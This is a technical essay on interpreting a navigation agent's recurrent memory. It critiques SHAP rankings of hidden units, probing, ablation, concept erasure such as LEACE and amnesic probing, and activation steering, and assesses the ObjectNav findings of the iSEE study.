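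Dwivedi and colleagues point out that iSEE cannot explain how several units jointly predict a concept. SHAP interaction values, also from Lundberg and colleagues, could fill part of this gap. They split a unit's share into its own effect and its joint effects with each other unit. For two units, the joint effect is

$$
v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)
$$

When A and B are both high and independent, their interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. Each unit's share of this is half, 0.125, and its own effect is 0.25. With 512 units, calculating the interactions for all pairs takes hundreds of times as long as ordinary SHAP, but a few hundred time steps would be enough to find the strongest pairs.

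There is less evidence than the number of dots suggests, because a dense cluster may come from one long stretch in which the agent stood near the same cupboard.

### Copies, spread-out codes and unstable lists

Suppose two hidden units always have the same value. Once a tree has split on one, splitting on the other adds nothing, so both versions of TreeSHAP give the first all the credit and the second none. The agent may use the copy that the tree left out. If the researcher trains each tree on a random subset of the units, different trees will split on different copies, and the credit will be divided among them. If five copies share a total importance of 0.5, each gets about 0.1 and ranks below a unit that has no copies and an importance of 0.2.

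The simplest way to find copies is to delete the top-ranked unit from the table and retrain. If the score hardly changes, other units carry the same information. A researcher can also group units that are nearly identical, for example those with a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9. To compute a group's importance, the researcher adds its members' shares at each time step and then averages the absolute values of these sums. Taking absolute values first would count shares of +0.4 and −0.1 as 0.5, although together they raise the prediction by only 0.3. The SHAP library also has an option that builds such groups into the game itself, which yields Owen values.

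A concept may also be spread over many units that each carry a different part of it. A list of the top ten would then wrongly suggest that only a few units matter. In principle, the importance scores should decline slowly from one unit to the next in such cases. Dwivedi and colleagues plotted the scores in descending order and generally found a sharp drop, which they take to mean that only a few units are relevant to each concept. The drop does show that the trees rely mostly on a few units, but it is weaker evidence about the agent, because trees that use one unit and leave out its copies would produce a sharp drop even if a hundred units carried the signal.

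Two further experiments separate these cases. In the first, the researcher trains new trees on only the top $k$ units, for $k$ = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and compares their scores with those of trees trained on $k$ random units. In the second, the researcher trains on all the units except the top $k$. Suppose the full probe has an AUC of 0.75, the top ten units alone reach 0.74, and the other 502 also reach 0.74. The top ten would then be sufficient for the prediction but hardly necessary. If the top ten reached only 0.62, the information would be spread across more units, at least in the form that trees can use.

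Rankings of the hidden units can change when the researcher refits the trees. Refitting with several random seeds, the usual check, doesn't test this under XGBoost's default settings. The library samples neither rows nor columns, so the seed has no effect and the rankings look perfectly stable. The researcher has to turn on sampling or, better, resample the 59 training episodes with replacement before each fit. Twenty fits at 8 seconds each take less than three minutes.

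The result to report is how often each unit appears in the top ten. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 512 units would share 0.2 units on average. An overlap of three is therefore far above chance, but seven of the ten units still differ. A unit that appears in 19 of 20 lists is a much better candidate for further study than one that ranked second in a single fit.

Retraining the agent is a stricter test. Hidden units are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 10 in one agent does not correspond to unit 10 in another agent of the same design. To claim that agents of this kind develop a unit for obstacles, a researcher needs to find a unit with that role in several independently trained agents. This takes a lot of compute, at 300 million training steps per agent, and the 2022 study reports only one trained agent for each combination of encoder and task.

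### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that both ways of treating correlated inputs have serious flaws. If $v(S)$ is the true conditional expectation, an input that the model never uses can get credit. For example, if two units are identical and a tree splits on only one, revealing either tells us the output, so the two would share the credit equally. If $v(S)$ instead ignores the correlation, as in the interventional version, the calculation runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. For a GRU, it would give the trees hidden states that are half from a kitchen and half from a bedroom, and the resulting output could be meaningless.

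Defenders of the method respond that the two definitions suit different questions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, recommend choosing between them according to the application. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), whose work the SHAP documentation cites, argue for interventional values on causal grounds. For iSEE, the interventional version is better for finding which units the trees use. Scoring each unit separately is a more direct way to find which units carry information about the concept than any version of SHAP.

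Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values match what people want from an explanation. Lundberg and colleagues had earlier shown 34 people the first fever-and-cough tree and asked them to divide the increase in risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. But agreement about one symmetrical tree is very weak evidence that SHAP helps anyone understand a model with 512 inputs.

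*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, any method whose shares add up to the prediction and are linear in the model can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour. One such question is whether the prediction would rise if an input rose slightly. For example, when the unit that tracks the target's direction is near the middle of its range, its share for "target straight ahead" is large and positive, but raising the unit's value further lowers the prediction.

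Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. With boosted trees, a researcher can easily do this by varying one unit while holding the others fixed and plotting the prediction. The theorem is a good reason not to conclude from a beeswarm plot that increasing a unit will make the agent represent the target as visible, but SHAP can still help researchers list candidate units.

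*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines relevance logically: an input is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. The paper constructs classifiers for which an irrelevant input gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The table for A and B shows a mild form of this problem. When A is low and B is high, B is irrelevant by this definition because A alone guarantees an output of 0, but B still gets a share of +0.125.

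The arithmetic behind that share is correct, because in the orders where B comes first, learning that B is high does raise the expected output. In later work with Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva attributed the problem to the choice of $v$ and proposed replacements that keep Shapley's averaging. The objection is strongest when someone uses SHAP to explain a single decision. In a ranking over thousands of time steps, A and B both have an importance of 0.25, which is the right result for two units with identical roles.

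### Other ways to choose units

The fastest alternative is to test each unit separately. The researcher fits a small classifier to each unit for each label and ranks the units by held-out score. With 512 units and 46 labels, this takes 23,552 quick fits. Identical units get identical scores, so one copy cannot mask another. However, the method misses units that are informative only in combination. A shallow tree is a safer choice of classifier than logistic regression, which would miss the direction-tracking unit described above when fitted to that unit alone.

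A sparse linear probe uses a weighted sum of at most $k$ units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used such probes on language models and varied $k$ to see how many neurons a concept needed. Single neurons in the middle layers could detect some concepts, while other concepts, in the early layers, required combinations of neurons. In a navigation agent with 512 hidden units, a researcher could test all 130,816 pairs, but there are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ sets of ten, so larger probes require a search method or a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

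Ranking the units by the size of their weights in an ordinary linear probe is less reliable. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) note in *HINT* that the weights are fair scores only if the neurons are independent, which they generally are not. HINT, a method for image classifiers, also gives neurons Shapley values for their contribution to a concept. Unlike iSEE, it retrains the concept classifier after randomising some of the neurons, so it measures how much a neuron adds to what a classifier can *learn*. If two neurons are identical, a retrained classifier can use whichever one remains, and both get credit. The drawback is that HINT must sample subsets of neurons and refit the classifier many times.

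Wang and colleagues also found neurons that contributed to several concepts. In one network, "bird" and "car" shared important neurons, and the bird classifier responded to car wheels. A unit at the top of the list for target visibility could also be important for several other concepts. To find out, the researcher has to compare the unit's rank across all the lists.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, build this comparison into the selection. They study TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, on four tasks with hospital emergency data, and look for neurons that respond to particular diagnostic codes. For each of 2,304 neurons and each code, they measure how unusually informative the neuron is about the code compared with the other neurons. They then compute how much of the neuron's total score comes from that one code, which they call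 selectivity. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different measure.)

They compare their search with two baselines. The SHAP baseline trains a logistic regression for each code and picks the neuron with the largest mean absolute SHAP value. The other picks the neuron with the best single-neuron classifier. The search did better than both on the two measures in all four tasks. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because the search evaluates every pair of neuron and code on those same measures and was very likely to score higher. The SHAP baseline also used a linear probe, not trees. The pairs the search selected were statistically significant in only two tasks, and no neuron's selectivity exceeded 0.73.

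The measure would need some adjusting for navigation, because the 36 reachability labels overlap so much that a unit devoted to obstacles would be informative about many of them and would appear unselective. Treating neighbouring spots as one concept would largely solve this.

A fair comparison of selection methods needs an evaluation that is independent of all of them. Antverg and Belinkov (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticise the common practice of ranking neurons with a probe and then evaluating the ranking with the same probe, because a high score might reflect a good ranking or just a powerful probe. For iSEE, this can be addressed by taking the top ten units from each method and scoring every list with several kinds of probe. If the SHAP list scores higher than the others only with tree-based probes, its units suit trees in particular.

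They also show that the neurons that encode information are not necessarily the ones the model uses, a criticism that applies to every method so far. *Neuron Shapley* avoids the probe by computing Shapley values for the network's own performance. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest values from Inception-v3, an image classifier, effectively destroyed its accuracy. For a navigation agent, $v(S)$ would be the success rate or SPL when only the units in $S$ are working. Estimating it for one subset would take dozens of episodes of up to 500 steps each, and a useful ranking would require thousands of subsets.

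## Switching units off to test whether the agent uses them

A probe can score well on information that the agent never uses, because training puts little pressure on the network to discard details it doesn't need. To find out whether the agent uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change the hidden state while the agent is acting and see how its behaviour changes.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated the problem in small language networks trained to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They trained some networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one network design, a probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy in the past-tense network and 82.9% in the ordinary one. Guessing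 would give 50%.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and about equal. In a simpler experiment, the networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect the "c" well above chance although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less information about the "c" but did the task equally well. A navigation agent with 512 units may likewise have more than enough capacity to store facts it never uses.

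### The ablation procedure

Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP does not imply causality, and they follow it with an ablation. They take the $k$ units with the highest SHAP importance for a concept and hold each one at its average activation over the training episodes. If $A$ is the set of chosen units and $m_i$ is the average of unit $i$, the edit at every time step is

$$
h_{t,i} \leftarrow m_i \quad \text{for every } i \in A
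$$

The agent then navigates without a human route. The researcher compares its SPL, success rate and episode length with those of the intact agent and of agents missing $k$ random units or the top $k$ units for another concept.

The policy layer computes a weighted sum for each movement, so the edit's immediate effect is easy to calculate. If a unit has a weight of 2 for "move forward", replacing its activation of 0.7 with its average of 0.1 lowers that movement's score by 1.2. If the unit's weights for the other movements are zero, the odds of moving forward fall to about 30% of what they were. The edited value also enters the next GRU update, where it can change all the other units. A researcher can separate the two effects by editing only the copy of the hidden state that goes to the policy layer and leaving the memory intact.

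The random control should use more than one set of units. If removing the top ten units does more damage than removing any of 20 random sets of ten, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The random units should also vary about as much as the chosen ones, because holding a nearly constant unit at its average does almost nothing. The test also needs enough episodes, since 100 episodes at a success rate near 50% give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Every version of the agent should attempt the same episodes to reduce the noise in the comparison.

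### What to put in place of a unit's activation

Replacing a unit's value with its average is often not a neutral edit. Suppose a unit is at 0.9 when the target is visible and −0.9 when it isn't. If the target is visible half the time, the average is 0, a value the unit never takes in normal operation. If the target is visible only 10% of the time, the average is −0.72, which is close to the unit's value when the target isn't visible. The edit then removes information and also leaves the agent in nearly the same state as if the target were permanently out of sight. The average also depends on the routes used to compute it, so human routes with deliberate collisions could give a different average than the agent's own routes.

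Setting the unit to zero is simpler, but it can disrupt the agent even when the unit carries no information about the surroundings. If a unit stays near 0.8 and has a weight of 3 for "move forward", setting it to zero lowers the score for that action by about 2.4 at every step, and the agent may stop moving properly. Zero is a normal value at the start of an episode, when the whole memory is zero, but it may be very unusual later on.

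Resampling replaces the activation with one that the same unit had at another recorded time step. The replacement is therefore always a value the unit normally takes, even if those values cluster at two extremes with nothing in between. But if the researcher draws a new value at every step, a unit that normally changes slowly will jump around and feed noise into the memory. Copying a run of consecutive values from another episode avoids these jumps.

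All these edits can produce combinations of activations that the agent has never encountered. For example, two units might always have opposite signs until resampling makes both positive. A researcher can check for this by measuring the distance from each edited hidden state to the nearest recorded one, then comparing it with the same distance for unedited states from new episodes. Trying several replacements also helps. If performance drops sharply with zeros but barely changes with averages or resampled values, the zeros themselves probably caused the drop.

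### What a drop in performance means

If removing the top obstacle units lowers SPL much more than removing comparable random units, the agent almost certainly depends on something in those units. It could be the obstacle information, but the same units could also carry the direction of the target or help keep the rest of the memory stable.

A drop in SPL is also too general to show that obstacle avoidance has failed. In the 2022 study, removing target units did more harm to the ObjectNav agent than removing reachability units, but SPL, success and episode length cannot show whether either edit made the agent worse at avoiding furniture. The total number of collisions is a poor measure too, because an agent that spins on the spot never hits anything. A better measure is how often the agent tries to move forward when the way is blocked:

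$$
\text{collision rate} = \frac{\text{forward commands with the way blocked}}{\text{time steps with the way blocked}}
$$

The researcher should also compute the rate of forward commands for time steps when the way is clear. Suppose the ablation raises the rate from 4% to 25% when the way is blocked and leaves it near 60% when the way is clear. This would be good evidence that the agent has become worse at responding to obstacles. If the rate also rose from 60% to 90% when the way is clear, the ablation might just have made the agent move forward more often everywhere.

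Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe an experiment on an image generator in which removing the units that represented trees produced scenes with fewer trees. In a navigation agent, a similarly specific result would be that removing obstacle units increases collisions but leaves target recognition intact, while removing target units impairs target recognition without increasing collisions.

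If performance doesn't drop, the agent may still use the concept. Other units may carry copies of the same information, or the GRU may recompute it from the next image. The test rooms may also be so open that the agent rarely needs to avoid anything. Researchers can switch off more units until new trees trained on the remaining ones can no longer predict the concept. But if the information is spread widely, this could require switching off hundreds of units, which would make almost any agent fail.

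### Removing a direction instead of single units

If a concept is spread over many units in fixed proportions, a researcher can remove that one combination and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with linear probes. They train a probe to predict the concept and project its weight vector $w$ out of the hidden state:

$$
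h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w
$$

The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, but another combination of units may still predict the concept. So they train a new probe on the edited states, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

They tested the method on BERT's word predictions, which were about 94% accurate before any edit in the setting shown here:

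| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe detected the start of a phrase quite well (always guessing the most common label would score 59.3%), but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information only in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six is a very small sample.

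They also tested whether they had removed too much, by giving the correct property back to the network as an extra input and retraining the final layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech. For grammatical relations, where they had removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the edit must also have removed other useful information.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. It makes the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the covariance between every unit and the concept to zero. One version uses the concept's true value at each step, which a simulator can provide. For a single concept $c$ with average $\bar c$, it is

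$$
h' = h - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h, c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)}\,(c - \bar c)
$$

Suppose a unit averages 0.5 when an obstacle is ahead and −0.1 when the way is clear, and the two cases are equally common. The formula subtracts 0.3 in the first case and adds 0.3 in the second, which makes both averages 0.2 and leaves the unit's other variation unchanged.

Once fitted, the standard version of LEACE needs no labels, but it can remove far more than the concept because it deletes a whole direction even if that direction's covariance with the concept is tiny. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the concept has as many components as the representation and LEACE sets the whole representation to zero. Erasing all 36 reachability labels from a navigation agent would remove at most 36 of its 512 directions, so the test would need a control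 that removes 36 random directions.

Even a perfect LEACE edit removes only linear information about a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept, which is a serious concern with boosted trees. For example, the unit described earlier that tracks the target's direction may average about 0 whether or not the target is straight ahead. The labelled version of LEACE would then hardly change it, and a tree could still detect that the target is straight ahead from values in the middle of the unit's range. The agent might also use this information, because the next GRU update is nonlinear, even though the edit makes every movement's score in the policy layer uncorrelated with the concept. A researcher should therefore retrain the trees on the edited states before claiming that the edit removed the concept.

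### Why removal guided by a probe can fail

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that performance can drop after this kind of removal even when the model did not use the concept. They trained text classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so the classifiers could not learn to use it and removing it should have had no effect. But when the concept was correlated with the correct answers in the data used for removal, repeated projection reduced the accuracy of a classifier that detects contradictions to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the concept.

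A probe for a concept also puts weight on features that are merely correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Projecting out the probe's weights then damages the correlated features too. Stopping early doesn't necessarily help, because the first projections can mix the two kinds of feature. In one of their experiments, a classifier that had not used the concept became sensitive to it after a few rounds of removal.

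The same could easily happen in a navigation agent. If target bowls usually stand on tables, an obstacle ahead and a visible target will often occur together. An edit meant to remove obstacle information might impair the agent's ability to recognise bowls, and its SPL would drop for that reason rather than because it lost the obstacle information. LEACE changes less than repeated projection, but it relies on covariance and cannot determine which of two correlated concepts a unit represents.

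One precaution is to fit the removal on a balanced subset of rows, in which obstacles are equally common with and without a visible target. In the experiment on contradictions, the classifier avoided the collapse only when the concept and the answers were uncorrelated. A later method, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses, removes the linear information about one concept while preserving the representation's covariance with a chosen task label. For navigation, that label could be whether the target is visible.

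### Writing a false value into the state

Switching units off can only show that an agent performs worse without them. A stronger test is to change the value they encode and predict what the agent will do. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) draws this distinction for language models. In a navigation agent, a researcher could make the hidden state resemble one with a wall ahead when the path is clear. If the agent uses that information, it should turn. General damage could make the agent wander or stop, but it is much less likely to make it turn as predicted in many different places.

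*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board. Linear probes used these numbers to predict whether the agent would later step onto a square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

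A probe has a vector of 32 weights for each possible answer, such as "never" or "from the left". The researchers added these vectors to the agent's memory to change its plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a longer route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a longer route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar length.

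| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent still solved the puzzle, but by a route the researchers had chosen. This is strong evidence that it uses what the probes detect. A control like this needs many random vectors. Across the five used here, the success rates for the agent's route had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points, so a single vector could have made the control look much stronger or weaker than it was.

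*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that sees a whole maze from above and looks for a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the trained network sometimes heads there even when the cheese is elsewhere. One layer of the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese.

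They then replaced the activations of those 11 channels with activations from other mazes and checked the network's preferred movement at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The movement changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Both edits bring in activations from another maze, so the comparison largely controls for the damage that any replacement causes. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the location of the cheese. A researcher could run the same comparison on a GRU by replacing the values of the obstacle units with values from time steps that have the same obstacle label, then with values from steps that have the opposite one.

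Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, though not to every location. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the shortest path to a square. The average over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move figures rather than success rates, so the agent has only about a 1.3% chance ($0.647^{10}$) of following a ten-step path with a mean of 0.647 without deviating.

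Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location outside these 11 channels. Ablating the 11 channels could therefore underestimate how much the network depends on that location. The direction of an edit also matters. Subtracting the difference between activations with and without the cheese made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

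Both networks have a memory or layer laid out like the board or maze, so the researchers knew where to write the false information. A GRU's 512 units have no such layout, and boosted trees don't provide a vector to add. The researcher can instead subtract the average hidden state when the way is clear from the average when it is blocked, and add a multiple of the difference:

$$
h' = h + \alpha\,\big(\bar h_{\text{blocked}} - \bar h_{\text{clear}}\big)
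$$

The two groups should be balanced for other concepts, such as the visibility of the target, or the difference will contain those as well. The strength $\alpha$ also needs care, because a large value can push units outside the GRU's range of −1 to 1. The researcher should choose $\alpha$ on separate episodes. On clear floor, the edit should make the agent turn more often. With the sign of $\alpha$ reversed, it should make the agent walk into a real wall.

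## Results for agents that search for an object

Dwivedi and colleagues trained two ObjectNav agents, one with each image encoder. The ResNet agent found its target in 45.8% of validation episodes, with an SPL of 0.23. The SimpleConv agent found its target in 12.4%, with an SPL of 0.056. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency in successful episodes, about 0.50 for the ResNet agent and 0.45 for the SimpleConv agent. The two agents therefore differ mainly in how often they succeed.

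Training ran for 300 million steps, but validation performance levelled off at around 50 million, so the researchers probed checkpoints from just after that point. Even the better agent failed more than half the time, so any information missing from its memory might still be present in a more capable agent's memory.

### What the trees could predict

The comparison includes four agents: the two trained ones and an untrained baseline for each.

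| Concept | Result on the validation episodes |
|---|---|
| Reachability, two grid steps straight ahead | ResNet agent: correlation 0.45, AUC 0.75, much better than the other three |
| Reachability in other directions | Weaker towards the agent's back |
| Target distance, direction, visibility and area | ResNet agent better than the other three |
| Visit history | ResNet agent better than the other three |
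| Distance and direction from the start | Poor, and the ResNet agent scored about the same as the baselines |
| Collisions | Poor for all four agents |

The score for reachability straight ahead was a correlation of 0.45, which is well above chance but accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the labels. The scores fell as the spot moved from the front of the agent to directly behind it, then rose again on the other side. Scores for the two larger circles followed a similar pattern.

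This pattern suggests that the information comes mostly from the current image rather than a remembered map. Even a brief record of the agent's forward steps would help predict the spots behind it, so the low score suggests that the hidden state keeps little information about the floor the agent has just crossed, at least in a form the trees can use.

A GRU can do better than this. *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022) uses linear models to probe two later ObjectNav agents for free space at 36 spots around the agent, as in iSEE. One agent was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was also trained to pick out the graph of objects and spatial relations that matched its observations so far. Free space in every direction was easier to predict from the second agent's memory, and the advantage was greatest behind the agent.

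Image features contain some information about obstacles before any navigation training. *Simple but Effective* (2021) trained a linear classifier on features from a ResNet trained only on ImageNet to predict how many steps the agent could take before hitting something. The classifier chose among eleven answers, from zero steps to ten or more, and was right 28.7% of the time in rooms it had not seen. Guessing uniformly would be right 9% of the time, although always choosing the most common answer would do better.

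The ResNet agent has the same frozen encoder as its baseline, so its advantage comes from the later layers. They may have learned to detect obstacles, or they may just distort the encoder's features less than random layers do.

### Visit history, starting point and collisions

The three visit-history labels record whether the agent has been at its current location before, whether it has been there with the same heading, and whether it has been there with the same heading and camera tilt. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the agent encodes visited locations to avoid returning to them repeatedly. The probe scores only weakly support this conclusion, because two simpler signals could also predict the labels.

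Two signals could let the trees predict whether the agent has visited its current location before, even if the hidden units store no locations. One is elapsed time. Early in an episode almost every position is new, while after 400 steps in a single room most are familiar, so a hidden unit that drifted upward during the episode would predict revisits. The other is the agent's last movement. If the location label counts the previous time step, any turn on the spot makes the current location a visited one, and the trees would only need to detect that the view had just rotated.

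Results from other agents are a reason to take the first possibility seriously. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) trained linear probes on agents that search whole buildings in Habitat, another simulator. The time step alone predicted how many steps an agent had spent at its current location better than any of the agent's memory vectors did. The probes could recover elapsed time from those vectors, but only imprecisely. In *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents*, a probe for revisited states reached a balanced accuracy of 52.1% on the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.2% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

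These agents, tasks and probes differ from those in the 2022 study, so the results here don't refute that study's result. Comparing rows at the same step number, and scoring only rows that follow a forward move, would show how much of the ResNet agent's score remains.

The poor results for distance and direction from the start are also evidence against a detailed memory of the route. An ObjectNav agent has no position sensor, so it would have to add up its own movements to know how far it was from the start. The task doesn't require this, since the target can be anywhere relative to the starting point.

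The low score for collisions is harder to interpret because it may only reflect a label attached one time step too early. Unlike an agent without vision, this agent also has a camera that gives it evidence of walls besides collisions.

### Is information crucial because the agent learned it?

Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that reachability, target information and visit history are crucial for ObjectNav because the successful agent encodes them better than the others do. But only one of the four agents performs the task well, so anything that distinguishes its memory from the others' will appear linked to success, whether or not the agent needs it.

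Training an agent to encode a concept doesn't necessarily help it, even when the concept is obviously relevant to the task. One experiment in *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* added an objective to predict which objects were visible at each step. Success on new houses fell from 62.4% to 54.8%, and SPL fell from 0.455 to 0.403. The paper's explanation is that most objects are out of view at any moment, so negative examples dominated the training signal. The experiment doesn't prove that visibility is useless to an agent.

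Probing checkpoints from different stages of training has the same limitation. Training changes the image features, the memory and the policy at the same time, so many other quantities would probably rise along with success. If reachability became easier to predict as success rose, that would be consistent with the agent needing it but would not show that it does.

### Units 10, 477 and 402

Units 10 and 477 are among the top four in the SHAP ranking for target visibility. High activations of unit 10 push the prediction towards "visible", while those of unit 477 push it towards "not visible". Unit 402 is among the top four for reachability straight ahead, and its high activations push the prediction towards "blocked".

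Dwivedi and colleagues illustrate unit 10 with two examples from an episode in which the target is a bowl. The agent faces the bowl in both. Unit 10 is negative when the bowl is about 3 m away and positive when it is about 1 m away.

The direction stays the same in these examples while the distance changes, so they fit a unit that represents distance or apparent size at least as well as one that represents visibility. In the caption, the top four units predict target distance, but in the text they predict visibility. The visibility label also depends on distance, because the simulator doesn't count far-away objects as visible.

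Unit 10 may also help to trigger the stop action. The agent succeeds if it stops within 1 m of a visible target, which is almost the same condition as the label. A researcher could check the unit's weight for "done" in the policy layer, and could also change the goal from "bowl" to "mug". If unit 10 stayed high after the change, it would be responding to bowls or nearby objects in general and not to the target.

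*Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (2023) gives some reason to expect such general responses. It examines the numbers that combine the image and the goal in a later ObjectNav agent. Frames with the most similar numbers tended to share an overall layout, such as a wooden table on the left. After the researchers forced the numbers through a small learned codebook, the most similar frames instead matched in whether the goal was visible and how close it was. A linear probe also predicted goal visibility more accurately with the codebook. Without one, an agent's representation may therefore mix the target with a lot of unrelated scenery.

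The examples for unit 402 are just as limited. The unit is negative when every marked spot ahead is free and positive when every one is blocked. Dwivedi and colleagues say it might be detecting obstacles. The beeswarm plot supports a weaker claim, that high values of unit 402 push the trees' predictions toward a blocked path.

A wall half a metre away also fills the image with a plain surface, hides most objects and often appears after a particular kind of movement. To test whether the unit detects obstacles, a researcher could compare its activations for a wall, a low footstool and a glass table at the same distance. A good control would be a picture of a wall, hung at the far end of an open corridor, because a unit that responded to it would be detecting the look of a wall rather than a blocked path. The AUC from this unit alone would show how much of the full model's AUC of 0.75 it can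 account for.

### What happened when the researchers removed units

The ablations used the ResNet agent and removed units by holding them at their average activations. Removing just 10 of the top units for target visibility caused a large drop in SPL, and removing more of them also lowered the success rate. Removing reachability units lowered SPL much less and raised the success rate. Removing random units, even 50 of them, had no significant effect on SPL, success rate or episode length.

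The target result is the best evidence in the ObjectNav half of the study that the agent uses information the probe found. A random set of 50 units contains on average only one of any given ten, so random removal usually leaves most of the target units intact. The order of the effects also makes sense, because an agent that is slower to recognise its target will first take longer routes and then, as the damage increases, run out of time.

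The same order would occur if the edit mainly suppressed the stop action. If the target is rarely visible in the training rows, unit 10's average is close to its value when the target is out of sight, and the agent might walk past several good stopping places before stopping. To separate poor recognition from failure to stop, the researcher could count how often the agent has the target in view within 1 m and moves on. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* similarly classifies failed episodes by whether the agent never noticed the goal, approached it and passed it, or got stuck nearby.

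Removing about 10% of the units did not harm the agent's performance, which Dwivedi and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundancy, meaning that several units carry the same useful information. But the agent would also be unaffected if the removed units carried nothing it used. Removing ten target units had a large effect, which suggests that the agent has no adequate copies of what those ten carry.

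### Does the agent use reachability to avoid obstacles?

In their conclusion, Dwivedi and colleagues state that the ObjectNav agent encodes reachability to avoid obstacles. If so, removing the reachability units should make the agent walk into furniture more often, but they did not count collisions.

SPL is a poor substitute for such a count, because a failed forward move lengthens the episode but not the route. An agent could bump into the same table twenty times before walking around it and still get the same SPL as one that avoided it from the start.

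The lower SPL after removal must therefore have another cause. SPL is the success rate multiplied by the average path efficiency in successful episodes. Since success rose, efficiency must have fallen. In an invented example, if success went from 0.46 to 0.50 and SPL from 0.23 to 0.20, efficiency would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. The agent travelled further to reach its targets, which is not the expected effect of simply losing obstacle avoidance.

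The claim may still be true, since the agent could get the same information from other units or from each new image. But to support it, the paper would need to report the collision rate with and without these units when the way is blocked. There is even less evidence for visit history, because the reported ablations did not target the units that predict it.

### Why did success rise?

Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that removing reachability units may have increased exploration. This would explain both the higher success and the lower SPL, because an agent that covers more of the room has more chances to find the target but takes longer routes. They did not report how much of the room the agent covered.

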